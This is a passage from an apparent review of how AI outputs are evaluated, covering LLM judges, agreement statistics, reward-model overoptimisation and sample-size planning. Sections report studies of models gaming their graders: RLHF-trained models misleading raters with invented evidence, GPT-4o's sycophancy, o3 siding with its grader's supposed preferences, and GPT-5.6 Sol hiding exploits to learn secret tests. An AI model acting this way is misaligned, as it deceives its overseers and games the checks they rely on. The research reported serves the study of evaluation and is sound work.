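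| | Right where the judge is right | Right where the judge is wrong | True score | Score from the judge's key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 80 of 80 | 5 of 20 | 85 | 95 |
| Model D | 80 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 95 | 85 |

The key marks C right when it makes the same mistake as the judge, and marks D wrong when it avoids that mistake. A model therefore loses one point each time it is right where the judge is wrong. With more than two possible answers, C sometimes gives a different wrong answer from the judge and gets no credit for it. This makes the reversal smaller, but the reversal disappears only if C's wrong answers never match the judge's.

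Real models don't satisfy the condition exactly, since a better model usually misses a few questions that a weaker one gets right. Dorner and colleagues used the answers of Llama 3 70B, which is 79% accurate on MMLU, to score ten of the best models on that test at the time. The ranking was badly scrambled, though not fully reversed. The effect could be weaker for an LLM judge that reads a model's explanation instead of comparing the answer with a fixed key, because the judge may recognise its own mistake.

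### How well judges reproduce a human ranking

In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) measured how closely recent judges reproduce single human votes and the ranking those votes imply. They took 4,000 comparisons between nine systems from Chatbot Arena, each with one user's vote, and had five judges compare the same answers, shown in both orders. The last column gives how many of the 36 pairs of systems the judge ranked in the opposite order from the voters.

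| Judge | Kappa with single votes | Pairs of systems in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.302 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.266 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.217 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.052 | 15 |

All five kappas are low, yet two judges reproduced the voters' ranking almost perfectly. One user's vote is a noisy label, and the judges could declare ties while the selected votes included none. Both lower agreement on single comparisons but don't necessarily change the ranking. Agreement with single votes, whether high or low, is therefore weak evidence about a judge's quality.

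Claude Haiku matched the voters better than the two larger Claude models. Han and Kim infer that its preferences are closer to those of Arena users, and warn that this doesn't make its verdicts more correct. An evaluator who wants to measure what Arena users prefer should choose Haiku over Opus, but these votes can't establish which model judges factual accuracy better.

### Changing the answer and watching the verdict

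A more direct test of validity is to change the property that the judge is supposed to measure. If an answer gets worse in that respect, its verdict should change, and if only the formatting changes, it should not. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, applied both tests to seven LLM judges. The construct was whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence allows. They proceeded as follows:

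1. A language model edited claims in two ways. Relevant edits made a claim broader, for example by changing "some" to "all", or more certain, for example by deleting "may". Irrelevant edits changed the format, tone or word order.
2. A model from a different family checked that each edit had changed only what it was meant to change.
3. Three people compared the two versions without knowing which was the edited one. Relevant edits stayed in the test only if a majority agreed that the edited version claimed more.
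4. The judges graded the claims. For each judge, Chen and colleagues set the cut-off that turned grades into verdicts so that the verdict stayed the same on at least 90% of irrelevant edits.

The last step makes the comparison fair, since a judge that changed its verdict at random would do so on many relevant edits. With the cut-offs set this way, the judges on average kept their verdict on 94.5% of irrelevant edits but changed it on only 31.9% of relevant ones. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict on 56.1% of relevant edits and the worst, Llama 4 Scout, on 9.3%. Judges changed their verdict more often when an edit made a claim broader (38.3%) than when it made a claim more certain (26.2%). They did worst when an edit removed a hedge such as "may", changing their verdict only 21.0% of the time.

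A judge like this can have a high agreement rate if relevant changes are rare. Suppose a test has 100 pairs of claims, and the verdict should change in only 10 of them. At the average rates above, the judge would miss nearly seven of those 10 changes but still be right on about 88 pairs, compared with 90 for a judge that never changed its verdict.

These results probably understate what judges can do now. Most of the seven judges were small or inexpensive models, and a judge might detect a stronger claim without changing the grade. But the 94.5% figure for irrelevant edits may be too favourable. Chen and colleagues excluded the edits that tested for length bias because the human annotators couldn't agree on whether added length changed a claim's meaning.

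### Predicting human votes from surface features

Chen and colleagues also looked at the labels that researchers use to validate judges. They trained simple predictors on surface features, such as punctuation, formatting and short sequences of characters, to guess which of two answers a label set marked as better.

| Label set | Origin of the labels | Accuracy of the surface predictor (guessing = 50%) |
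|---|---|---|
| MT-bench | Human votes | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | How each pair was built | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | How each pair was built | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | How each pair was built | 54.7% |

Guessing is therefore too low a baseline for a judge. On MT-bench without ties, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time. That is 35 points better than guessing but only about 18 points better than a predictor that can't understand the answers. Two people agreed with each other 81% of the time, about 14 points better than the predictor.

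The MT-bench voters did not necessarily judge by appearance. The models that wrote the answers ranged from very weak to leading, and each has habits of formatting and length. A predictor could learn to recognise a good model from those habits even if the voters preferred that model for its content. The predictors also did much worse when Chen and colleagues trained them on one label set and tested them on another, so part of what they learned was specific to each set. Even so, a judge could reach 67% on MT-bench in the same way as the predictors, and we could not tell this from its agreement rate.

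Surface clues are hard to remove. RewardBench was designed so that the preferred answer would not be systematically longer. As a result, a rule that always picks the shorter answer is now right on 59.7% of pairs. RM-Bench did better by including several levels of style for every pair, which makes style a poor guide to the right answer.

### Checks that don't use human labels

Because human labels are expensive and sometimes wrong, some evaluators look for evidence that doesn't need them. One option is to borrow a reliability statistic from exam research. KR-20 measures internal consistency, which is how far the items of a test rise and fall together. For a checklist of K yes/no items,

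KR-20 = K / (K − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total scores)

When a share p of answers satisfies an item, the item's variance is p × (1 − p). If the items are unrelated, the variance of the totals equals the sum of the item variances and KR-20 is 0. If answers that satisfy one item tend to satisfy the others, the totals vary more and KR-20 rises towards 1.

For Zhu's science answers, KR-20 is almost the same whether it is calculated from the correct marks or from the judge's marks, despite the judge's errors. Each checklist had 10 items, and according to the correct marks, answers satisfied about 55% of them, so the item variances add up to about 10 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 2.48. The totals had a standard deviation of 2.16 and therefore a variance of 4.67. KR-20 for the correct marks is then 10/9 × (1 − 2.48 / 4.67), or about 0.52, which is close to the value given earlier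 for the judge's marks.

The coefficient mostly reflected how Zhu had built the answers. The near-perfect match is partly a coincidence. Errors spread at random would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47, but the judge's errors occurred together in the same answers, which raised it again. One judge and 13 questions are too few to show how large this effect usually is. Another borrowed statistic, the dependability index, was only 0.54 to 0.68 even for the correct marks, depending on the pass mark.

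Zhu proposes also computing such a coefficient on the correct marks, and reporting how often the judge wrongly accepts or rejects each checklist item. Five of the 130 items accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors, so rewriting those five would be a sensible first step. Both the coefficient and the error rates require correct marks for at least a sample of answers.

Repeating the judgement doesn't replace human labels either. Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash gave repeatable verdicts (test-retest reliability above 0.95) but favoured answers in one position. When it saw every pair in both orders, the share of wins for the first position differed from 50% by 12.5 percentage points.

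A second judge from another company helps in some cases. Han and Kim looked at 23 pairs of systems for which the human votes showed a clear winner. GPT-6 Luna reached a clear conclusion on 14 pairs and was right on 7. When Han and Kim also required Haiku to agree, 7 of the 8 remaining conclusions were right, but 15 pairs had no conclusion. Haiku and Gemini Flash-Lite were each right on 22 of the 23, and requiring them to agree didn't help because they made the same mistake. A team without human votes can't know which of these situations it is in. A second judge also wouldn't have caught the miscount in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, because the fault was in the question the judges had to answer.

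### When agreement is good evidence

People who rely on agreement can reply that no single test establishes validity, and that comparison with careful human ratings is one of the best tests available. It is especially good at exposing bad judges, because if raters apply a clear definition and agree closely with each other, a judge that doesn't match them is almost certainly measuring something else or making many errors. Tiwari's two small judges failed a test of this kind. But a judge that agrees closely with the raters may still share their mistakes or rely on surface features.

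*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) compares an automatic judge's scores with those of its author, an expert in econometrics, who scored a sample of responses without seeing the judge's scores. The kappa between them was 0.786. The paper appropriately treats this agreement as "one line of evidence" for the automatic scores and notes that the check covered only one of the models, under one condition.

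The shop's 85% figure would be much more informative if the engineers also reported the definition of helpfulness that the raters and the judge both used, and how often two raters agreed on the same answers. They should count the good answers that the judge fails and the bad ones that it passes, separately for A and B. Those counts would have exposed the reversal in the earlier example, where the overall agreement rate was the same for both versions. They should also report how well a predictor that sees only length and formatting matches the raters. Chen and colleagues argue that agreement counts as evidence only where people clearly outperform such a predictor.

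The engineers can also test the judge on answers they have edited. They could take 50 good answers about refunds and make two copies of each, one with the wrong refund amount and one with the sentences in a different but equally clear order. A valid judge of helpfulness should fail most of the copies with wrong amounts and pass most of the reordered ones. The engineers know which copies are wrong because they made the changes, so this part of the check doesn't depend on what raters notice.

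## Do measures stay valid when systems are trained on them or surpass them?

The checks described so far test a judge on answers that nobody has selected for their scores. But when the shop's engineers use the judge to choose between versions, or train a new version to score higher, they keep the answers that score highest. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the judge overrates it. This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

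### How selection finds a measure's errors

Random error is enough to make selected scores misleading. Suppose the engineers write 20 versions of the assistant's instructions. The versions' true quality has a standard deviation of 1 point, and so does the error in the judge's average mark for each version. The version with the highest mark will score about 2.6 points above the average, but its true quality will be only about 1.3 points above the average. The share of the apparent gain that is real equals the reliability of the scores, which is 0.5 here. If the errors are normally distributed, a version with a higher mark is still better on average, but by less than the marks suggest.

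Rare, large errors do more harm. One in 200 of the assistant's drafts might promise a refund the shop doesn't owe, and the judge might mark these drafts above any honest answer. A validation sample of 500 drafts would contain two or three of them, which would hardly affect the agreement rate. But if the assistant writes several drafts for each customer and sends the one with the highest mark, 5% of customers get a false promise with 10 drafts, 39% with 100, and more than 99% with 1,000, even though the judge is as accurate on ordinary drafts as before.

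### Systems tuned on text metrics

Summarisation researchers ran into this problem early. According to Chaganty and colleagues, a 2008 paper by Conroy and Dang reported that developers in the DUC summarisation challenge had optimised their systems for ROUGE until the scores were indistinguishable from those of human-written summaries, but human ratings of the systems had hardly improved. Chaganty and colleagues also cite a 2016 translation study as a case where raising a metric's score can lower human ratings.

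Some translation systems now select drafts much as the imaginary assistant does, outputting the one a learned metric scores highest. WMT's organisers warned about their automatic ranking in 2025 because of this practice. Ranking the systems with a different learned metric only partly solves the problem, because two metrics trained on the same human ratings are likely to share some errors. Tuning may also explain part of chrF's lead over learned metrics that year, since developers had less reason to tune their systems on chrF.

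### Over-optimised reward models

Developers often train chat models with a reward model, which is a learned metric that predicts which of two answers people will prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), training adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens to true quality as this continues. Human ratings at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people:

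1. The gold model, with 6 billion parameters, picked the better answer in 100,000 pairs.
2. Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained smaller reward models on these choices.
3. They optimised a language model's answers against a smaller model, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n, which means taking the highest-scoring of n drafts.
4. They scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the smaller model's score kept rising. For best-of-n, the gold score followed

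gain in gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast the smaller model's errors offset that improvement. The distance d measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the language model would normally write. Its square is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the gain peaks at 1 point with about 148 drafts and drops to 0.66 with 60,000. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

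Normally distributed random error can't explain the fall, because it would never make the gold score go down. The smaller models must also have made a more harmful kind of error, like the judge's error about refunds. Larger reward models and more comparisons both improved the results.

Some newer methods train the language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found over-optimisation in these methods too. Correcting for answer length did not prevent it and may have made it worse.

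Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their mathematical model, no method can gain more than

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true quality among possible answers, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise this limit and may do harm. For best-of-n, this means that doubling the comparisons supports roughly twice as many drafts. The gain itself grows very slowly. If it is proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 40%.

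Aouad and colleagues tested the formula over that range with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. With error-free labels, √log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the best gold score. For the smallest reward model, log M without the square root explained almost as much (99.0% against 99.2%), so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root.

### Training against human raters

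All three studies used a language model in place of people, so none could show what happens when people themselves can be misled. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with real raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using ordinary RLHF on two tasks with known right answers. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. They trained one version with a reward model based on people's judgements of similar arguments, and another with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes. In the other task, a model wrote programs and was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, which resembled the checks that human raters made.

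Paid raters then judged whether outputs from before and after training were correct. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

| | Questions, reward from judged arguments | Questions, reward from Arena votes | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in share of outputs approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
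| Share of wrong outputs approved, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The share of outputs that were correct barely increased. In the first column, raters ended up less accurate than a coin toss. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards they were consistent, and their invented evidence was more convincing. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and some of its wrong programs passed every test the raters thought of. Raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become careless.

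The three-minute time limit explains part of the effect, because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which few people can read that quickly. The models were also small, with 7 billion parameters. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong outputs misled people far less, so RLHF itself was not at fault. The run with Arena votes also shows that a new panel of raters isn't much protection, because the raters had similar weaknesses to the people who supplied the votes. A tendency to miss errors in assertive answers, for example, would affect both groups.

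A similar problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI soon withdrew the update. In an explanation quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping such behaviour in check.

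None of OpenAI's numerical tests had given a clear warning. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that its offline evaluations generally looked good and that the small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers had been concerned about the model's tone. The thumbs data may not have been the only cause. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's early assessment that several changes, each of which looked beneficial alone, may have caused the problem together.

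In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Data from real users therefore doesn't protect against flattery if it records only whether they liked an answer at the time. The shop's count of customers who have to contact it again is harder to improve through flattery, because a customer who is flattered but gets no refund will still write back. But the count would improve if the assistant made complaining so tiresome that customers gave up.

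### Choosing which votes to show

Developers can exploit human votes without training on them, by submitting many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied about 2 million Chatbot Arena comparisons and found that the site let some companies test models privately and withhold the scores. Meta tested 27 private versions in one month before it released Llama 4. In a simulation, choosing the best of 10 versions raised the published score by about 100 points, a lead that corresponds to winning roughly 64% of votes against a model with the original score.

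Luck would account for little of a 100-point gain. If 27 versions were equally good and each score had a standard error of 5 points, the highest score would be only about 10 points above that version's true level. Gaining 100 points by choosing the best of 10 versions would require scores with a standard deviation of about 65 points, so voters would have to actually like some versions more than others. The published score would then be a fair estimate of voters' preference for that version. It would be misleading if the company released a different version, or if readers took it as a measure of general quality.

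Votes can also become training data. When Singh, Nan and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Some of that gain may be useful to people who ask such questions, but it isn't evidence that the model improved equally on other kinds of questions. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena leaderboard, and they disclose this.

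### Code that passes its tests

Flattery can't change the result of an executable test, but the test can leave out part of what makes code good. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared test results with whether code was fit to merge, meaning a project could add it without substantial extra work. In its *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two open-source projects and passed the hidden tests in 38% of attempts. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its solutions and found none fit to merge, including the four that had passed. Those four would have needed an estimated 26 minutes of work each on average, mainly because they lacked adequate tests, documentation or formatting.

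METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) later made a larger comparison. Four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) by five models, without knowing who or what had written them. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, which counts a task as solved if the code passes its tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. Even after this adjustment, about half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged, and acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below test scores.

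Reviewers rejected some patches for poor style, and others because they broke other code or didn't fix the problem. The models had only one attempt, while human developers can usually revise their code after a review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may differ for current models.

These results show that the tests measure only part of the construct, but not that training widened the gap. If it had, test scores should have risen faster than acceptance by maintainers. METR did find that they rose 9.6 points a year faster, but with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that led the benchmark when they came out, the difference was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. Training could still plausibly widen the gap, because developers now use automatic tests as training rewards, and these give no credit for readable code.

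Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers often write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may fail a different solution that works. Training on such tests would reward a model for guessing the original solution.

### Models that track the grader

A model may also learn to work out what its grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this in OpenAI's o3, using versions saved during reinforcement learning and before any safety training. It is hard to detect, because a model that aims for a high grade and one that aims to do what developers want behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model believed about the grader:

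1. They made two copies of the same saved version.
2. They trained one copy on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents said the reverse.
3. They gave both copies a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.
4. They compared how often each copy broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
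|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version sided with the grader much more strongly, whichever behaviour the documents said the grader rewarded. On 14 coding evaluations, versions from later in training also tended to follow the grader's supposed preferences on style, such as which quotation marks to use, though the strength of this trend varied between evaluations. The results come from one training run and don't show how the released o3 behaves, since these versions had no safety training.

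If the shop's assistant were trained against a judge, it could behave well on every quality the judge can check and badly on the rest. A high agreement rate between the judge and people wouldn't reveal this if both looked only at the final answer. Højmark and colleagues also report that in one case from METR's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's secret tests.

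### Judges facing stronger systems

A measure can also lose validity without anyone training on it, because the systems improve. Suppose a rater notices 90% of obvious errors and 20% of subtle ones. An old system makes 20 obvious and 5 subtle errors per 100 answers, so the rater finds 76% of its errors (19 of 25). A new system makes 2 obvious and 5 subtle errors per 100 answers, so the same rater finds 40% of its errors (an average of 2.8 of 7).

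Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured such a decline on difficult maths problems. They divided models into a weaker group, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and a stronger group, which solved 42% to 50%. They trained judges to pick the correct answer from a pair written by the same model. In all nine combinations of judge model and training method, judges trained on the weaker group's answers were less accurate on the stronger group's answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points.

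Some of this loss came from outdated training, since training new judges on the stronger models' answers raised accuracy on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points. Part of it could also be that stronger models' mistakes are harder to spot. The new judges were also usable on the weaker models' answers, where their accuracy ranged from 3.3 points below the old judges' to 2.1 points above. New questions often lowered accuracy more than new models did. On questions absent from their training, the change in judges' accuracy ranged from a 10.2-point drop to a 0.6-point gain.

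Retraining worked here because the maths problems had known answers, so the labels stayed correct however strong the models became. For tasks without known answers, people have to supply the labels, and their judgments may also become less accurate as models improve. As the theorem on corrected scores showed, a judge weaker than the system it evaluates does little to reduce the number of human labels needed.

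### Whether people or automatic scores fail first

Whether human raters or automatic scores fail first depends on the task, what the evaluation is meant to measure, and how much time the raters have.

| What the evaluation is meant to measure | What failed first | What revealed the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of summaries by systems tuned on ROUGE | The automatic metric | Human ratings |
| Whether code is fit to merge | Executable tests | Review by maintainers |
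| Whether a difficult program is correct | People with ten minutes | A full set of tests |
| Whether an answer about a long passage is correct | People with three minutes | Labels from people without a time limit |
| Whether a chat model is too agreeable | Offline evaluations and quick user feedback | Wider use, after early doubts from expert testers |

The two rows about code favour different measures. Wen and colleagues' programming problems had 34 tests each on average, which covered cases that a rater with ten minutes was unlikely to try. METR's maintainers could see poor structure and damage to other code, which the benchmark's tests didn't check. Tests therefore tend to stay valid longer when someone can specify the correct behaviour in advance, while expert review tends to stay valid longer when part of the construct is hard to specify.

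When systems are trained on them, crude metrics probably stop tracking quality before human ratings do on most free text, because people can easily see the tricks that raise the scores. Wen and colleagues mention a summariser trained on ROUGE that produced barely readable text. But whatever fools a reward model trained on human preferences may also fool people, in which case human ratings can rise with the automatic score while quality stays the same.

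For research proposals and business advice, it is harder to tell whether the judge or the experts will fail first. Evaluators usually test a judge on such tasks by comparing it with experts, and they count every disagreement as the judge's mistake. If a system's proposals became too good for the experts to assess, a judge that recognised the proposals' quality would score worse than one that repeated the experts' errors.

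## How to choose a measure for a given evaluation

No measure is best for every evaluation, so the choice has to start from the decision that depends on the result. These steps, taken in order, cover most cases:

1. Name the decision and the construct.
2. Ask whether a program can check correctness. If it can, write the test and keep human ratings for whatever the test leaves out.
3. Decide on the smallest difference that would change the decision, and work out how many ratings it takes to detect it.
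4. Run a pilot with several raters per output.
5. Measure the automatic score's bias on each system separately.
6. Choose human ratings alone, automatic scores alone, or automatic scores corrected with human ratings.
7. Repeat the checks when the system, the judge or the users change.

The shop's engineers have to decide whether B should replace A, and the construct they want to measure is how helpful customers would find the answers. A script can check the refunds, and B shouldn't go into service if it gets those wrong, however much people like its tone. The script can't check whether an answer is clear or suits the customer's situation, so the remaining steps apply to those qualities.

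### The smallest difference that matters

Suppose raters see both versions' answers to a question, in random order, and pick the better one. If the versions are equally good, B wins half the time. The number of comparisons needed to detect a real lead is

comparisons = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / (B's win rate − 0.5)²

The 1.96 limits false positives to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the lead if it exists. The 0.25 is the variance of a single vote when the two sides are nearly even.

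| B's true win rate | Human comparisons needed | With a judge whose verdicts correlate at 0.6 with the votes |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 196 | 126 |
| 55% | 785 | 502 |
| 52% | 4,900 | 3,140 |
| 51% | 19,600 | 12,560 |

The rule of thumb given earlier, 2.63 divided by the squared margin, requires about a third more comparisons because it gives a 90% chance of detection. Under either rule, halving the margin quadruples the number of comparisons. At 51%, B gives the better answer on only two more questions per 100 than A does. Few teams would pay for 19,600 ratings to detect such a small difference, and the engineers can decide in advance to treat such versions as equal.

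The last column assumes that the engineers correct the judge's verdicts with the human votes and that the judge can mark a far larger pool of comparisons. Under these assumptions, the number of human votes needed falls by the square of the correlation, or 36%. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a formula for the number of votes needed when the pool is smaller. For a 55% win rate, the engineers need about 516 votes if the judge marks another 10,000 comparisons, 565 if it marks 2,000, and 609 if it marks 1,000.

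A correlation of 0.6, which corresponds to 80% agreement by the earlier calculation, may be optimistic for two versions of one assistant. GPT-4 reached 70% agreement on closely matched models, and at that level the number of votes needed falls only from 785 to about 660. Gao and colleagues also mention a risk of overconfidence when evaluators use the same ratings to tune the correction and to calculate its error. It is sensible to collect somewhat more votes than the formula gives.

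### What to learn from a pilot

How much disagreement to expect among raters depends on the task. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, place rating tasks on a scale. Tasks such as counting how often a name appears in a document are at one end, where any disagreement is a mistake. Labelling images is in the middle because the rules are clear but some pictures are ambiguous. Tasks such as identifying sexist language are at the other end, where raters draw on their own beliefs and evaluators should record the range of opinion.

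To reduce mistakes, Kraus and Kroll recommend practice questions, short tasks and a small pilot in which the researchers look into each disagreement. But they warn against defining a subjective quality too tightly. They describe a study of television violence whose designers concentrated on getting raters to agree. The study put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as a crime drama, which few viewers would have done.

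Kraus and Kroll also describe how they chose between two filters meant to keep controversial questions away from a company's AI assistant. Out of 7,795 questions, the stricter filter flagged 988 that the other let through, and let through only 23 that the other flagged. They showed 50 of the 988 to 80 people who resembled the assistant's users, and asked whether each question called for a subjective or value-based answer. Each question got about 16 ratings. Agreement was low (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.21), but the average ratings leaned towards yes, so they chose the stricter filter. That conclusion goes a little beyond the data, because they didn't ask the raters whether the assistant should refuse such questions.

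The pilot also supplies the two variances needed to plan the main study. Suppose four people rate each of 50 answers from 1 to 5. The rater noise is the average variance among ratings of the same answer, here 0.60. The 50 average ratings have a variance of 0.45. Averaging four ratings leaves a quarter of the rater noise, 0.15, so the variance between answers is 0.30. A single rating therefore has a reliability of 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.60), or 0.33. Testing researchers call this a generalizability study, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter, applies the method to AI evaluation.

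### More outputs or more raters

With n outputs and k raters for each,

variance of a system's average = (variance between outputs + rater noise / k) / n

For a fixed number of ratings, assigning one rater to each output gives the most precise average, as in the earlier example of 2,000 ratings. The engineers should therefore add outputs rather than more raters per output, as long as new outputs are easy to produce.

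Sometimes they aren't, because an expert has to write each question or read a long document before rating anything. The best number of raters per output is then

k = √(cost of adding an output / cost of one rating × rater noise / variance between outputs)

With the pilot's variances, this gives two raters per output if adding an output costs as much as two ratings, and four if it costs as much as eight.

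Evidence from real ratings mostly favours labelling more items over collecting more labels per item. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) compared ways of spending a fixed budget on labels for emotions in dialogue. Spreading the labels across more items did better than concentrating them on fewer at all 15 budgets tested, and significantly better at 14. WMT's organisers also favour covering more items. *In the Blind* (2026) counts 102,060 annotations of 48 systems' translations in the 2026 campaign, with only 19.2% of passage-system pairs annotated more than once.

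The advice changes when the goal is to measure the range of opinion itself. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, describe a Google Research method for dividing a budget between items and raters. According to The Decoder, the research found that about 1,000 ratings can be enough if the division is right. Scores based on a majority vote need many items with few raters each, while measuring the range of opinion takes fewer items and many more raters for each. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, the best number of raters per item on DICES, a set of safety ratings of conversations, rose from 40 to 100 when the analysis accounted for individual raters' habits. Deciding whether one particular answer is bad also takes several raters.

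### Building and testing an automatic score

A team with a new product may have a little user feedback but no suitable metric. Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMetrics*, present a way to build one from about 80 pieces of feedback, such as thumbs up or down:

1. A language model proposes criteria and turns them into 17 LLM judges, most of which score a single criterion or follow a rubric.
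2. A search picks the most relevant candidates from these judges and a collection of 48 existing metrics.
3. A regression gives each remaining metric a weight according to how well it predicts the feedback, and drops the weakest.
4. A report lists the weights, so that the team can see what its users seem to value.

The table shows rank correlations (Kendall's τ) with human feedback when Qwen3-32B did the judging.

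| Task | AutoMetrics | Ordinary LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified sentences | 0.316 | 0.294 |
| Chatbot answers | 0.342 | 0.334 |
| Product descriptions | 0.382 | 0.272 |
| Code completions | 0.145 | 0.025 |
| Travel plans | 0.365 | 0.276 |

The method helps most on the product descriptions and code completions, which have no standard metric. But all the correlations are modest, and with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the correlation for travel plans was −0.034, compared with 0.199 for an ordinary judge. A metric like this is more useful for finding promising versions than for choosing the final one.

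Whichever score the team uses, people have to rate some outputs to test it. Teams usually choose these outputs at random, but a small random sample can give a misleading correlation between the score and human ratings. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) uses other language models to find a more representative sample. The judge and the other models first score every output, which shows how closely they agree overall. The program then draws 20 random samples and keeps the one in which their agreement is closest to their overall agreement. People rate only the outputs in that sample.

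Across 15 datasets, this reduced the average error in the estimated correlation by 18.7% and the number of human ratings needed by 32.5%. It was also better than random selection at showing whether a judge had reached a required standard. The method relies on the other models disagreeing with the judge in similar ways to people, so it may help little if all the models make the same mistakes. It is also designed to give a good estimate of the correlation rather than an unbiased one, so evaluators who plan to correct the judge's scores should still choose outputs at random for that purpose.

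The type of label also affects how many items an evaluation needs. *AltRA-Test* (2026) tests whether a judge can replace human raters when each rater has labelled only a few items. In its simulations, more items were needed when the labels were yes/no or when each item had few ratings.

### Human, automatic or corrected

A correlation doesn't show whether the judge favours one version, so the engineers also need to estimate its bias on A and on B. In the earlier example of 200 rated answers, the judge was 10 points too generous, with a standard error of 2.7 points. If the engineers rate 200 answers from each version, the difference between the two biases has a standard error of about 3.9 points. Even if the biases look identical, the true difference could still be 7 points. A pilot of this size can reveal a large difference in bias, but it's too small to show that a judge is fair enough to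 settle a close comparison.

Established metrics can have the same problem. When Gao and colleagues compared Czech–Ukrainian translation systems, they were less likely to detect some real differences using the metric MetricX alone on 880 passages than using human ratings of 80 passages. More data should have made the metric's test more sensitive, so they conclude that the metric was biased for some pairs of systems.

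| What the pilot and past evaluations show | Choice |
|---|---|
| The difference in bias between systems is much smaller than the difference that matters | Automatic scores alone |
| The bias is large or uncertain, but the score predicts individual ratings fairly well | Corrected scores |
| The score barely predicts individual ratings | Human ratings alone |

Correction is also worthwhile only if the votes it saves would cost more than the judge. In the 55% example, it saves about 283 votes, which would cost about $140 at $0.50 each or $5,660 at $20 each for experts. At the lower price, running and maintaining the judge could easily cost more than the votes. If the engineers can afford only a few dozen ratings, the uncorrected score may be the better choice under the break-even formula, provided they know from past versions that its bias is small.

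### Four cases

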